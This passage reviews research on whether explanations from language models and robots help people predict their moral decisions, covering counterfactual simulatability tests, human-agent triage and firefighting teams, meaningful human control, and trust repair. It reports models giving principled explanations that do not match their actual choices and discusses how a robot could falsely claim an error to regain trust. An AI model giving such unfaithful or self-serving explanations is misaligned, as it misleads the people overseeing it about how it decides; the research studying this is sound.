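Chen and colleagues proposed judging explanations by their counterfactual simulatability, meaning how well someone who has read the explanation of one answer can predict the model's answer to a related question. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about how the model answers questions, even though the answer about penguins is correct.

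A dilemma that Mayne and colleagues gave to GPT-5.2 shows how the test works for a moral decision.

1. The researchers ask a question and record the answer and explanation. Here a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it followed the principle of not taking active measures.
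2. They choose a related question. In this case they swapped the two groups, so that the women were straight ahead.
3. A predictor, who may be a person or another model, sees the first question, the answer and the new question, and predicts the new answer.
4. The predictor reads the explanation and predicts again. Anyone who believes the explanation will expect the car to continue straight.
5. The researchers put the new question to the model and compare its answer with both predictions. GPT-5.2 swerved into the men.

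The men die in both answers, as the rule "When the numbers are equal, I spare the women" would have predicted. The principle that GPT-5.2 stated predicted only the first answer. A single pair of answers can't prove that GPT-5.2 follows the rule about sparing women, because a model may answer the same question differently another time. But Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question, which makes an accident less likely. Asking each version of the question many times would settle whether the pattern is an accident.

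*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same two predictions, without and then with the explanation, to isolate what the explanation adds. Mayne and colleagues calculate the benefit as

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If a predictor gets 60 of 100 answers right without explanations and 70 with them, the explanations have removed 10 of its 40 mistakes, a normalised gain of 25 per cent. A negative gain means that the explanations added mistakes.

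Chen and colleagues measured precision, the share of correct predictions of a model's answers to follow-up questions that its explanation seemed to settle, and generality, which is higher when those questions are more varied. Precision was about 80 per cent on questions with two possible answers, where guessing gives 50. The study had no condition without explanations, so this doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. But when the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83 to 38 per cent, so the measure does detect bad explanations. Explanations that people considered more plausible were not more precise, which is a reason to distrust a persuasive moral argument as a guide to a model's next decision.

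Other tests of faithfulness don't need a predictor. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* changes one factor in the prompt and checks whether the decision changes and whether the new explanation mentions that factor. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares how strongly each concept in a question affects the answers with how often the explanations imply that it did. These checks can expose an explanation that leaves out the sex of the pedestrians. But merely mentioning it wouldn't teach anyone the rule, since someone who reads "I considered how many men and women there were" still doesn't know whom the car would spare.

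Predicting a model's answer is easier when only two answers are possible. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) observes that a reader may correctly predict that a news summary will mention an opening ceremony, but can't predict the summary's wording. Similarly, a nurse might predict that a model will advise her to be honest with a dying patient, but not what it will suggest she say.

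### People predicting GPT-4

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) reports a test with 28 volunteers. They were bachelor's, master's and doctoral students, and 18 of them rated themselves very familiar with language models. The questions were factual, not moral, and came from StrategyQA, a collection of yes-or-no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The researchers collected explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, but the volunteers saw only those from GPT-4, a model from 2023.

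The researchers chose 50 questions and wrote or generated seven follow-ups to each. In the first phase, participants saw a question, the answer a "robot" (GPT-4) gave, and a follow-up question. They rated their confidence, predicted whether the robot would answer the follow-up yes or no, and wrote down how they had decided. In the second phase, they also saw an explanation. The researchers told them to predict the robot's answer even if they thought it was wrong.

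| Follow-up question | Right without explanation | Right with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key word with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Supposes that a condition were different | 36% | 40% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
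| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain of two percentage points is about 14 more right answers in 700. If every prediction were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large about four times in ten. Although predictions improved little, if at all, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. No group repeated the task without explanations, so practice may account for some of the extra confidence.

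The follow-up questions that changed a condition are the most relevant to moral decisions, because people who want to understand a robot's choice will ask what it would have done if something had been different. Participants did worse than guessing on these questions, with or without an explanation. The instructions had listed "opposite conditions, opposite answer" as a typical way to reason, which would have misled participants whenever GPT-4 kept its answer. The explanations also often didn't cover the changed condition. One participant noted that the explanation assumed "all conditions align" and couldn't tell whether the robot would still think a dealer could buy a Boeing 737 if they didn't.

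The written comments also show that explanations worked when they stated a criterion that people could apply to the follow-up and that GPT-4 applied too. At other times a persuasive detail misled people. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the robot would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of people abandoning a correct first prediction because of a detail that didn't determine the model's answer.

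Hong and Roth also had two language models make the predictions, and these seemed to benefit far more than people did. The weaker model gained about 31 percentage points on average and the stronger one about 15. But the models, unlike the people, could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer. In one condition, the weaker model's accuracy rose from 48 to 81 per cent, mostly because it attempted more questions. It attempted 57 per cent of the questions without explanations and 91 per cent with them, while its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84 to 88 per cent.

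### Moral dilemmas compared with other decisions

Mayne and colleagues ran the largest of these tests to include moral decisions. They evaluated 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, using five language models as predictors. Six datasets covered topics such as heart disease, income and whether an employee would leave. The seventh consisted of Moral Machine dilemmas, in which a car must kill one group or another.

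On average across the datasets, explanations helped with every model. The predictors were right 64 to 75 per cent of the time without them and 70 to 82 per cent with them, and the normalised gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. The gain varied widely between datasets, however, from 6.0 per cent for the moral dilemmas to 42.8 per cent for diabetes.

For six of the 18 models, explanations of moral choices made the predictions significantly less accurate. After reading Gemma 3 12B's explanations, the predictors made about 30 per cent more mistakes about its moral choices, but about a third fewer mistakes across all seven datasets combined. A model's explanations can therefore be misleading about its moral choices even if they are informative about its answers to medical questions.

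Mayne and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from differences between datasets, because the datasets also vary in difficulty and features. But they cite *Walk the Talk?* as also finding lower faithfulness on ethical issues. When they tested two models on questions about social stereotypes, the normalised gains were again low, at 9.4 and 2.9 per cent.

Even where explanations helped predictors, much of the benefit didn't depend on the model explaining itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, and the replacements still produced roughly nine-tenths of the normalised gain. A model's own explanations were slightly better in every family of models, which suggests that they contain some information about how it decides. On the moral dilemmas, this advantage was only 0.9 percentage points.

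Part of the benefit also came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect the model to change its answer too often. Without explanations, they predicted a change in 17 to 39 per cent of the cases where the model kept its answer. With explanations, they did so in 12 to 20 per cent. An explanation that leads readers to expect consistency helps them predict the model when it is consistent, but misleads them when it is not, as in the case of the swapped pedestrians.

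Random variation in the answers doesn't account for most of the failures. For one model, Qwen3 32B, a predictor that always knew the most likely answer could have reached a normalised gain of 78 per cent, while the explanations achieved 36 per cent. Mayne and colleagues called an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors were wrong after reading it, which happened in 6 to 15 per cent of cases. That label is a little too strong, because some of the predictors may have been wrong before they read the explanation.

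It is uncertain how far these results apply to people. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human predictors on factual questions nearly as well as the humans agreed with each other. But in Hong and Roth's study, a language model made the same prediction as people only about 60 per cent of the time, where random guessing would produce 50 per cent agreement.

### Lofty reasons for every choice

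To study what kind of reasons models give, Kasat and colleagues gave 13 models six dilemmas, including the trolley problem and whether a poor person may steal food, and collected more than 600 responses. Other language models scored the responses on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale of moral reasoning, which runs from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The scoring models placed 86 per cent of the responses in the top two stages, compared with about 20 per cent of people's reasoning, by Kasat and colleagues' estimate. The average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for the stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem.

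Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism" and conclude that the models respond to different problems in a logically indistinguishable way. That conclusion is too strong, because two answers at the same stage can rest on different principles and recommend different actions. But the finding does show that a high-minded tone carries almost no information about the choice. If a model invokes human dignity in every dilemma, a listener can't use that phrase to predict what the model will do in the next one.

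Overall, the choices and the stages of the reasons were fairly closely associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one). But some models, especially mid-sized ones, gave reasons from the top two stages for choices that fitted stages 3 and 4 better. Kasat and colleagues regard this as a contradiction between justification and action. The evidence for that is weak, because Kohlberg's stages describe reasons, and people at the same stage may choose differently. Swapping the pedestrians is a better test because it needs no theory of which choice goes with which reason. No human checked the scoring, and Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that models trained to sound principled may overrate principled language.

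### Predicting what a model will do about a friend's crime

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* finds overall that models' choices follow what they call right. Its experiment, from April 2026, is relevant to what people should assume about a model before it explains anything. Six models received 1,296 prompts about someone who witnesses a crime. The crime ranged from minor to critical, and the culprit from a stranger to a member of the witness's family. On average, the models answered yes more than 90 per cent of the time when asked whether it is right to report the crime or "Do you report it?", but only about half the time when asked whether people report it.

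Suppose a witness sees their best friend burgling a house. The model o3-mini answered that reporting the burglary is right, because personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the duty to act. It also predicted that loyalty would keep people from reporting it. Someone who wants to know what such a model will decide should therefore ask it what is right.

Anyone who always guesses "report" will be right more than nine times in ten without any explanation, so a prediction test would need cases where the models are less likely to report. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* found that the models reported less often when the witness was closer to the offender and more often when the crime was more serious, so the test should use minor offences by people close to the witness.

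The models' stated reasons matched their answers. Explanations for reporting tended to use words about fairness and authority, while explanations for staying silent tended to use words about loyalty. But the prompt asked for the answer before the reason, so the models may only have written reasons to suit their answers. A stricter test would use pairs of prompts that differ only in the relationship and, where the answer changes, check whether the explanation mentions the relationship.

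The models in these experiments answered questions in text and did not control robots. A model that answers "yes" to "Do you report it?" might behave differently if it ran a home robot that could call the police on its owner's brother. Other software may also process the model's decision before the robot moves. Someone testing the model's explanations would have to compare people's predictions with what the robot does next, because the model's next answer might not match the robot's behaviour.

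## Explanations in teams that share moral decisions

In most experiments on explanations, people read at their own pace and the situation doesn't change while they think. A doctor or firefighter who works with a machine may have to decide whether to read its explanation while a patient gets worse or a fire spreads. Researchers in the Netherlands have studied such teams in simulations of hospitals and burning buildings, where a person and a software agent share decisions about who gets help.

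### What counts as control

These researchers mainly want to know whether the person keeps meaningful human control. The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that nobody would be answerable for what the weapons did. It has no agreed definition, but *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) starts from two proposals. A NATO research group requires that people can make informed choices early enough to bring about the effects they want and prevent the ones they don't. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that the system respond to people's moral reasons, and that its actions trace back to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of the system.

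Understanding is part of control in both proposals. For Van der Waa and colleagues, being "informed" includes being able to predict what the system will do, which a prediction test measures. But the person also has to choose in time, and reading an explanation leaves less time to do so.

One proposal is to measure control by whether the person feels in control, whether the team follows ethical guidelines, and whether it acts on the person's own moral values. None of these criteria tests understanding. If an agent happened to decide well and its human partner felt comfortable, the team could score highly on all three without the human having any idea how the agent decided.

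### Triage with no time to read

Seven Dutch health professionals played the doctor in a simulated emergency department during a pandemic. Four had done triage as volunteers and three worked in hospitals. In each round they had to send 16 patients to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited. After a round on their own, the professionals worked with an agent in three different ways:

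- **Advice:** The agent recommended care for each patient, and the human made every decision.
- **Divided work:** The agent took the routine patients and left the moral dilemmas to the human, such as two patients with an equal claim to the last bed. The human could change who dealt with whom.
- **Supervised autonomy:** The agent decided about every patient, using values that the human had stated in a questionnaire. The human could watch and ask for explanations but not step in.

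Depending on the design, the agent could explain how confident it was, which facts about the patient had affected its decision, or why it had chosen one option over another.

The professionals hardly used these explanations. One said the text took too long to read. Another, who was supervising the autonomous agent, pointed out that reading one explanation meant missing three other patients and the decisions about them. In the divided-work design, two left patients with the agent without checking its reasons, because checking would have slowed the team down. In interviews afterwards, though, all seven called the explanations useful. Ratings collected only at the end would not have shown that the professionals had mostly not read them.

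Participants relied on their assumptions about the agent instead of reading its explanations. Many changed their decision when its advice differed from their own opinion. One reasoned that "all those other doctors probably know best", and another ignored the explanations because he thought the agent represented other doctors. But the researchers had built the advice from the answers of ten people who were not experts. An explanation could have corrected this mistake if the participants had read it.

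The professionals felt that they learned more from watching the autonomous agent than from its explanations. They could still have missed much of its scoring rule. A patient got 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average ones and 1 for mild ones. The agent then added or subtracted a quarter of a point for each social characteristic that the human had chosen to prioritise. It assigned patients who scored 2.5 or more to intensive care.

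Suppose a doctor had given priority to people under 60 and to people with children. A father of 50 with average symptoms would score 2 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5. A childless woman of 70 with severe symptoms would score 3 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 2.5. If one bed were left, the autonomous agent would give it to whichever of them came first. The doctor may have wanted age and children to matter only between equally sick patients. She could not learn from a list of the facts that counted (symptoms, age, children) that the agent used them differently. She would need to see the points, or happen to notice such a pair among the 16 patients.

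People most often asked for an explanation when they disagreed with the agent. This is a sensible way to save time, but it misses cases where the agent makes an acceptable decision for a bad reason. If the agent gave a bed to a man because of his profession, and the doctor would have given it to him because he was the sickest, she would agree with the decision and nothing would prompt her to ask about it.

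The professionals felt most in control when the agent only advised them. All of them were uncomfortable with the autonomous agent, and none felt that filling in the questionnaire had given them control, although their answers shaped its decisions. When they divided the work with the agent, most struggled to keep track of the overall situation, partly because the agent could fill a bed they were counting on.

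The comparison between designs is weak evidence. It comes from seven people who all tried the designs in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected their opinions. The paper also gives inconsistent counts of how many preferred the advising agent, from three to all seven. The finding that participants seldom read explanations is more convincing, because it recurred in all three designs and they gave the same reason each time.

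### Feeling in control and following the guidelines

In *Measuring Meaningful Human Control in Human–AI Teaming* (2025), Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues tested the three designs on 21 people with no medical background. They measured the three aspects of control. Subjective control is how much control people say they had and how satisfied they are with their decisions in hindsight. Normative control is the share of decisions that a medical expert judged to comply with the triage guidelines. Moral control is how well the decisions match the person's own views on whether age, gender, marital status and profession should count.

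Subjective control did not differ significantly between the designs. Participants rated their control about the same whether they or the agent had made every decision. With 21 participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but the health professionals had described a large one. Either the two groups experienced the autonomous agent very differently, or a short questionnaire is a poor measure of how much control people feel. Participants did report a lighter moral burden when the agent decided.

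The designs did differ in normative control. Only 54 per cent of all decisions complied with the guidelines, largely because there weren't enough beds. Compliance was highest when the human and agent divided the patients, and next highest when the agent gave advice. Van den Bosch and colleagues attribute this to the human having the final word. However, people working alone also had the final word, and they complied least often. They always worked alone in the first round, so inexperience may explain their low compliance, but the result doesn't support the claim that human authority alone improves compliance.

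Some participants broke a guideline on purpose. They sent a severely ill but otherwise fit patient to the ward to keep an intensive care bed free for someone in worse condition, which let them follow the guidelines more often across the whole group of patients. The agents couldn't recognise this change of aim. An agent that correctly explained why the guidelines required intensive care for that patient would still miss the human's reason.

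The scores for moral control were close to zero in every design, including the one in which the agent followed values the participant had stated. If those values noticeably influenced the agent, a working measure should have given a positive score there. The researchers suspect that they asked about values in an unsuitable way. They compared team designs, not explanations, so their results can't show whether explanations improve any of the three kinds of control.

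### Explaining who should decide

An agent that divides work with a human also has to explain why it keeps one decision and hands over another. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, compared such explanations in a simulated fire. Each of the 72 participants supervised a robot that searched 14 offices for victims. The robot sometimes faced decisions such as whether to send firefighters in to rescue a critically injured person.

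The robot predicted how morally sensitive each decision was on a scale from 0 to 6. To build the formulae for this, the researchers asked firefighters which facts mattered and had 54 other people rate example situations. Take a rescue where the temperature is above the safety threshold and the victim is far from the source of the fire. The formula is then

sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × minutes until the building may collapse.

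With 40 minutes left, the sensitivity is 4.47. Each participant worked with two versions of the robot. The less autonomous version handed over every decision with a sensitivity above 3.5, so it would leave this decision to the human. The more autonomous version had a threshold of 5, so it would make the decision itself. The human could overrule either allocation.

All participants saw the situation, the options, who would decide and the predicted sensitivity. One group saw nothing more. A second also saw how much each fact had raised or lowered the sensitivity (feature contributions), and a third saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

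People placed more moral trust in the less autonomous robot, meaning that they thought it was more ethical and sincere. They also agreed with it more, and their score for meaningful human control was slightly higher with it (51 per cent against 47). Their confidence in the robot's competence, called capacity trust, did not differ significantly.

Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer more involvement, but fewer than a third of the participants stated that preference. Only 38 of the 72 noticed a difference between the robots, although one left 71 per cent of the decisions to them and the other 19 per cent. Of those 38, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot and 11 the more autonomous one. Nearly half the participants missed this large difference, so their mental models of the robots were remarkably poor.

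The type of explanation had no significant effect on either kind of trust, on how far people said they agreed with the robot, or on the control score. But people who saw the possible consequences took more decisions back from the robot than the other two groups did. With the more autonomous robot, this difference grew once the sensitivity passed about 4.1, so they weren't just taking over every decision. The number of victims they rescued did not change significantly.

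The researchers interpret this as people accepting more moral responsibility, and some participants gave human responsibility as their reason. But the effect was small. Across all three groups, people took over only 27 per cent of the decisions that the more autonomous robot kept but the researchers thought a human should make.

The feature contributions were the faithful explanation, because they came from the formula that allocated the decisions. The researchers wrote the consequences by hand, and the formula didn't use them. The explanation that changed people's behaviour therefore described what was at stake, not why the robot had kept the decision. Someone who reads that firefighters could get hurt may sensibly want to decide for herself, without knowing anything about how the robot allocates decisions. The explanation helps her exercise control, but its effect on her behaviour isn't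 evidence that she understands the robot.

### What would have changed the allocation

Wu (2024) tested a different addition to the same kind of task in a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, *The influence of robot explanations on human-robot teamwork for firefighting*. In the study, 40 students supervised a firefighting robot that showed feature contributions. Half of them also saw which changes to the facts would have made the robot allocate the decision the other way. A program found these changes by searching combinations of altered facts. Wu calls these explanations contrastive, but in the terms used here they are counterfactual. For example, under the formula above, the less autonomous robot would have kept the decision if the building had had 60 minutes left instead of 40, because the sensitivity would have been 3.47.

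| Average rating | Without counterfactual | With counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity trust (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 5.82 |
| Moral trust (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 5.39 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (1 to 5) | 3.89 | 3.59 |

Wu reports that capacity trust rose significantly (p = 0.029) but moral trust did not. The first result is less certain than that p-value suggests, because the printed figures fit a one-sided test for paired measurements, although the two groups consisted of different people. An ordinary two-sided comparison of the averages gives a p-value of about 0.06. The same test gives nearly the same p-value for the fall in satisfaction, so the evidence that the counterfactuals lowered satisfaction is about as strong as the evidence that they raised capacity trust.

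The students who saw counterfactuals also overruled the robot less often, in 1.6 per cent of cases compared with 6 per cent, though this could be chance (p = 0.09). Wu suggests that they understood the robot better. They may equally have trusted it more and checked it less, and the thesis has no test of understanding that could distinguish between these explanations. This was a student project with 20 people per group, recruited through personal contacts, so these results are worth following up in a larger study but are too weak to guide robot design.

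The master's thesis *Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control* (Zhang, 2022) came closer to testing understanding. In its simulated rescue, a team leader first ranks characteristics of the victims, such as age and vital signs, by importance. The robot then uses this ranking to choose whom to rescue, so the leader sees the effect of her instructions only later. The robot explains which of two example victims it would rescue, and which different ranking would have led it to choose the other. The explanation varies the leader's values rather than the situation, but it shows her what she would have to change.

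The explanations improved people's awareness of the situation, including their ability to predict what would happen next, but did not significantly change how much control people felt they had. This is another reason not to use people's sense of control as a substitute for their understanding.

### What a time limit does to an explanation

In the triage task, a person who read one explanation could miss seeing three patients. The firefighters' supervisors had more time. The statistics in Verhagen and colleagues' paper imply about 1,900 decisions in 144 tasks of up to 15 minutes, or roughly one a minute. Explanations of consequences affected behaviour there, and some of Wu's participants complained that the robot's messages came too slowly. Explanations can therefore still be useful under a time limit, but only if a person can take them in before the next decision.

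It also favours facts about the case over facts about the machine. When the triage agent stopped showing statistics such as a patient's chances of survival, five of the professionals missed having them. The statistics helped them decide about the current patient, whereas learning the agent's scoring rule would have helped only over many patients. It would be better to teach the rule before the shift, when reading doesn't take time away from patients and people can practise on invented cases. None of these studies tried this.

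### Which studies tested understanding

| Study | Explanations compared | Evidence about understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Waa and colleagues | None | Interviews and self-ratings |
| Van den Bosch and colleagues | None | None |
| Verhagen and colleagues | Basic, feature contributions, consequences | A quiz that formed part of the control score |
| Wu | With and without counterfactuals | None |
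| Zhang | With and without explanations | Questions about the situation and what would happen next |

Even the two studies that asked people factual questions didn't isolate their understanding of the machine's moral choices. One of Zhang's questions was how long the robot would take to reach the next victim, rescue them and bring them back. To answer, people had to know whom the robot would choose, how far away that victim was and how fast the robot moved.

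Verhagen and colleagues paused each task twice for a quiz. They took the lowest of five component scores as the control score: felt control, awareness of the situation, understanding of the robot, appropriate interventions and a sense of one's own moral responsibility. Understanding of the robot was the lowest most often, in 39 per cent of cases, so if better explanations could improve it, they might also raise the control score.

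But the quiz was not suited to showing which explanation did this best. It asked where the robot had found a victim, what it would do next and when it handed decisions over. The right answer to the last question was always that the predicted sensitivity was above or below a threshold, and all three groups saw that prediction with every allocation. No question asked which robot decisions would become more sensitive if the facts changed, which feature contributions could have taught. The paper doesn't compare the groups' quiz scores either. The quiz could easily have described a new rescue, in the same heat and at the same distance from the fire but with 20 minutes left before collapse, and asked who would decide. The sensitivity would be 5.47, so both robots would leave the decision to the human.

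## Whether explanations change understanding or only approval

People who hear why a robot made a moral choice may blame it less, trust it more or think it fairer without getting any better at predicting its next choice. This is most likely when the robot tells them why its choice was good.

Suppose an elderly man lives with a care robot that his daughter pays for. He stops taking his heart pills and asks the robot to keep this private, but it tells his daughter. If he asks why, the robot might give a causal explanation, such as "You had missed your pills for three days." Or it might give a justification, an explanation that names the norm or value the action upheld, such as "Protecting your health matters more than keeping your secret."

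Philosophers distinguish between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of an act whether or not they moved anybody. A justification can defend an act with a normative reason alone. The care robot may have told the daughter only because it reports everything to whoever pays for it, but the man's health would still be a good reason to tell her.

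### Blame for the act and trust in the robot

Phillips and Malle (2025), in *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, studied robots that have to break one norm to keep another, so some people will disapprove whatever the robot does. In three experiments with a total of 3,596 people, justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than explanations that only told people why it had acted. This was true even when participants disagreed morally with what the robot had done. The advantage appeared repeatedly, so it is probably real, but samples this large can also detect small differences.

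Phillips and Malle conclude that people blame the robot for the particular act while appreciating its general competence to make trustworthy decisions. Whether that is reasonable depends on what they are trusting the robot to do. If the justification is true, the man with the heart pills now knows that the robot puts his health before his privacy. He has reason to trust it more to call an ambulance and less to keep a secret about his health. A general rating of trustworthiness can't show this difference. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) argues that people's trust should match what a robot deserves, both overall and for each function. If the man came to trust the robot more with everything, including secrets, the justification would have won him over without his using the information in it.

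Another experiment found that a robot's account of its priorities only partly repaired trust. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), people carried out a simulated military mission with a virtual human or a robot that led the way and warned of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and taken the fastest route despite the risk. Participants rated its ability, its benevolence (whether it cared about their welfare) and its integrity (whether it followed principles they found acceptable).

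| Partner's explanation | Ability | Benevolence | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| It failed to detect the threat | Repaired | Repaired | Repaired |
| It chose speed despite the risk | Repaired | Not repaired | Not repaired |

The results were the same for human and robotic partners. The explanation about speed is close to a justification because it is based on putting the mission first, but it put the mission ahead of the participants' own safety. Someone who learns that her partner will risk her safety to save time ought to think that partner less benevolent, so benevolence ratings may have failed to recover because people understood the explanation. Ability ratings did recover, which fits Phillips and Malle's conclusion that people can object to a choice and still think the robot competent.

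The same results suggest how a dishonest designer could exploit explanations. A robot that had deliberately taken a risk would recover more trust by claiming that it had made a mistake. People who believed this would expect better sensors to prevent another such incident, but the robot would take the same risk again.

Giving people a moral reason doesn't always change their judgments. *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* tested five ways for a robot to explain morally ambiguous behaviour: that it served the robot's own interests, or other people's, or that it was good, logical or normal. When people saw the robot on video, the choice of explanation made no significant difference. When they met it in person, they held it less responsible for behaviour related to liberty or oppression if it appealed to what was normal, but their trust did not change significantly.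 Appealing to what is good or normal is vaguer than naming the norm that prevailed in a conflict, which may be why it had less effect. In the simulated fires, too, the type of explanation made no significant difference to trust.

Trust can also recover without any information about how a robot decides. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* compared apology, denial, explanation, compensation and silence after a robot had broken people's trust by acting immorally or performing badly. Compensation worked best, although people cannot learn from it what the robot will do next time.

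### When an explanation makes a decision seem fairer

Fairness Theory, which comes from research on organisations, suggests what people want to hear about a decision that goes against them. *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) lists the theory's three components as reduced welfare, conduct and moral transgression. These correspond to three questions: would I have been better off with another decision, could the decision-maker have acted differently, and should it have?

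*How Counterfactual Fairness Modelling in Algorithms Can Promote Ethical Decision-Making* (2024) applies the theory to AI advisers, programs that recommend decisions to managers. It proposes that programmers design these advisers to explain what would, could and should have happened under other conditions. In an experiment, recipients perceived explanations as fairer when they included such scenarios.

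Suppose a nurse asks for Christmas off and the adviser recommends refusing. It might explain that the ward would be short-staffed without her, that no colleague could cover for her, and that the one other person on leave should have priority because his child is ill. In the terms used here, the first reason is contrastive because it compares two decisions. Only the second implies a counterfactual, that she could have had the time off if a colleague had been free. The third is a justification. The experiment therefore supports a mixture of explanations and doesn't show that the counterfactual part produced the result.

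A decision can also seem fair without being fair. If the adviser had in fact refused the nurse because she had complained about her manager, the same three sentences could still make the refusal seem fair. She would then expect to get her leave next year, when the colleague's child is well.

People are less likely to follow instructions from a robot than from a human, largely because they feel the robot treats them less fairly, according to Valentina Pitardi, a marketing researcher at Surrey Business School, in an interview with the business school SKEMA (*Pr. Valentina Pitardi*, 2025). Ye and Robert studied this in security robots in *Trusting Security Robotic Authority* (2026), whose title names two kinds of fairness, interactional and distributive. Interactional fairness concerns how an authority treats people, including whether it gives them reasons, while distributive fairness concerns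 who receives which benefits and penalties. Clear explanations and consistent enforcement both increase trust in robots in positions of authority, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's October 2026 report on the study, *Robots are enforcing rules. How they treat people matters*.

Consistent enforcement gives people evidence about the rule a robot follows. A visitor who sees a security robot stop everyone without a badge can predict that it will stop her too if she forgets hers. If she has only an explanation, she has to trust that the robot follows the rule it states. A study could test the effect of the explanation alone by using a robot that clearly explains the badge rule but lets some people through without a badge. If visitors trusted this robot as much as one that enforced the rule consistently, they would be trusting the explanation over what they had seen.

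### What a robot owes people, and what it could get away with

One argument for justifications is that people owe them to each other. *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2015) describes moral competence as including moral communication, in which people criticise one another and answer criticism with justifications, excuses and apologies. On this view, the man whose secret the robot gave away is entitled to hear which norm it put above his privacy, because otherwise he can complain about the outcome but can't dispute the priority behind it.

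A justification can also teach people more than a causal explanation, because a norm applies to many situations. If the robot says "You had missed your pills for three days," the man learns little about what it would do if he fell or started drinking. The norm "Protecting your health matters more than keeping your secret" applies to both cases. He still can't be sure whether the robot would report a single missed vitamin, because the norm doesn't specify how serious the danger must be. But if the justification is faithful, he has learned something about the robot's values.

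An explanation's wording doesn't show whether it describes how the machine decided or only persuades. *Responsible (use of) AI* imagines a rescue robot that tells a victim it wants to help, then drives past because it has to follow a pre-programmed route. The victim immediately sees the robot act against its statement, but people who hear a justification after the event may never see such a contradiction. Language models can also give principled reasons for choices that follow some other pattern, as in the case of the swapped pedestrians.

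How convincing a reason sounds may matter more to listeners than whether it is true. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch describe earlier research which found that people suspect hidden risks or bad intentions when a robot makes an overly generous offer, such as a cookie with two dollars, without sufficient explanation. The robot in those studies said that it had eaten cookies with friends, which Lebrun and colleagues considered implausible for a robot. According to their title, a plausible explanation reduces the suspicion. The robot's offer was not a moral decision, but a false reason for a moral decision can also be as plausible as a true one.

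People may be harder to persuade than this suggests. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of moral decisions in the military, participants received advice from a robot or a human. Those advised by the robot often questioned its moral understanding, even when they agreed with its advice. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None described following the robot blindly, and those who followed its advice gave their own reasons, for example that fewer people would die.

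This is some reassurance that people won't blindly obey machines, but it doesn't show that they can tell true justifications from false ones. Someone who distrusts the morals of every computer will reject a robot's explanation even when it is true. These participants were also making the decision themselves, so they had reason to think the case through, whereas the man with the care robot hears the justification only after the robot has acted.

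When a machine uses an explicit moral principle, a program can derive the justification from the formula that produced the verdict. This gives designers a better answer to the worry that a justification may not reflect the real basis for a decision. Other machines could arguably be trusted without knowing the real basis for their decisions if someone independently checked that every decision can be justified. The machine's own justifications are not a reason to trust it, because a machine able to find the best argument for anything it does will also find one for many of its bad decisions.

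### Adding a prediction test to the trust rating

*Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* recommends measuring the effect of explanations with both a trust scale and a measure of behaviour, such as whether people rely on the robot or comply with it. Using both would show whether people act on the trust they report. To find out whether people understand the robot, researchers also need to test whether they can predict what it will do.

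Such a test could use two versions of the care robot. One puts the man's health before his privacy but otherwise keeps his secrets. The other reports anything unusual to whoever pays for the robot. Both tell the daughter about the pills and justify it by saying that his health is important. Participants rate how much they trust the robot and then predict what it will do in three new cases.

| New case | Health-first robot | Payer-first robot |
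|---|---|---|
| He hurts himself in a fall; his daughter pays for the robot | Tells her | Tells her |
| He loses money at cards; his daughter pays for the robot | Keeps the secret | Tells her |
| He skips his pills again but now pays for the robot himself | Tells her | Keeps the secret |

The fall case can't distinguish between the two robots. In the other two cases, any prediction that is right for one robot is wrong for the other. Participants know the same things about both robots, so their predictions should be the same on average. If 80 per cent of the predictions in these two cases follow the stated norm, 80 per cent will be right for the health-first robot and 20 per cent for the payer-first robot.

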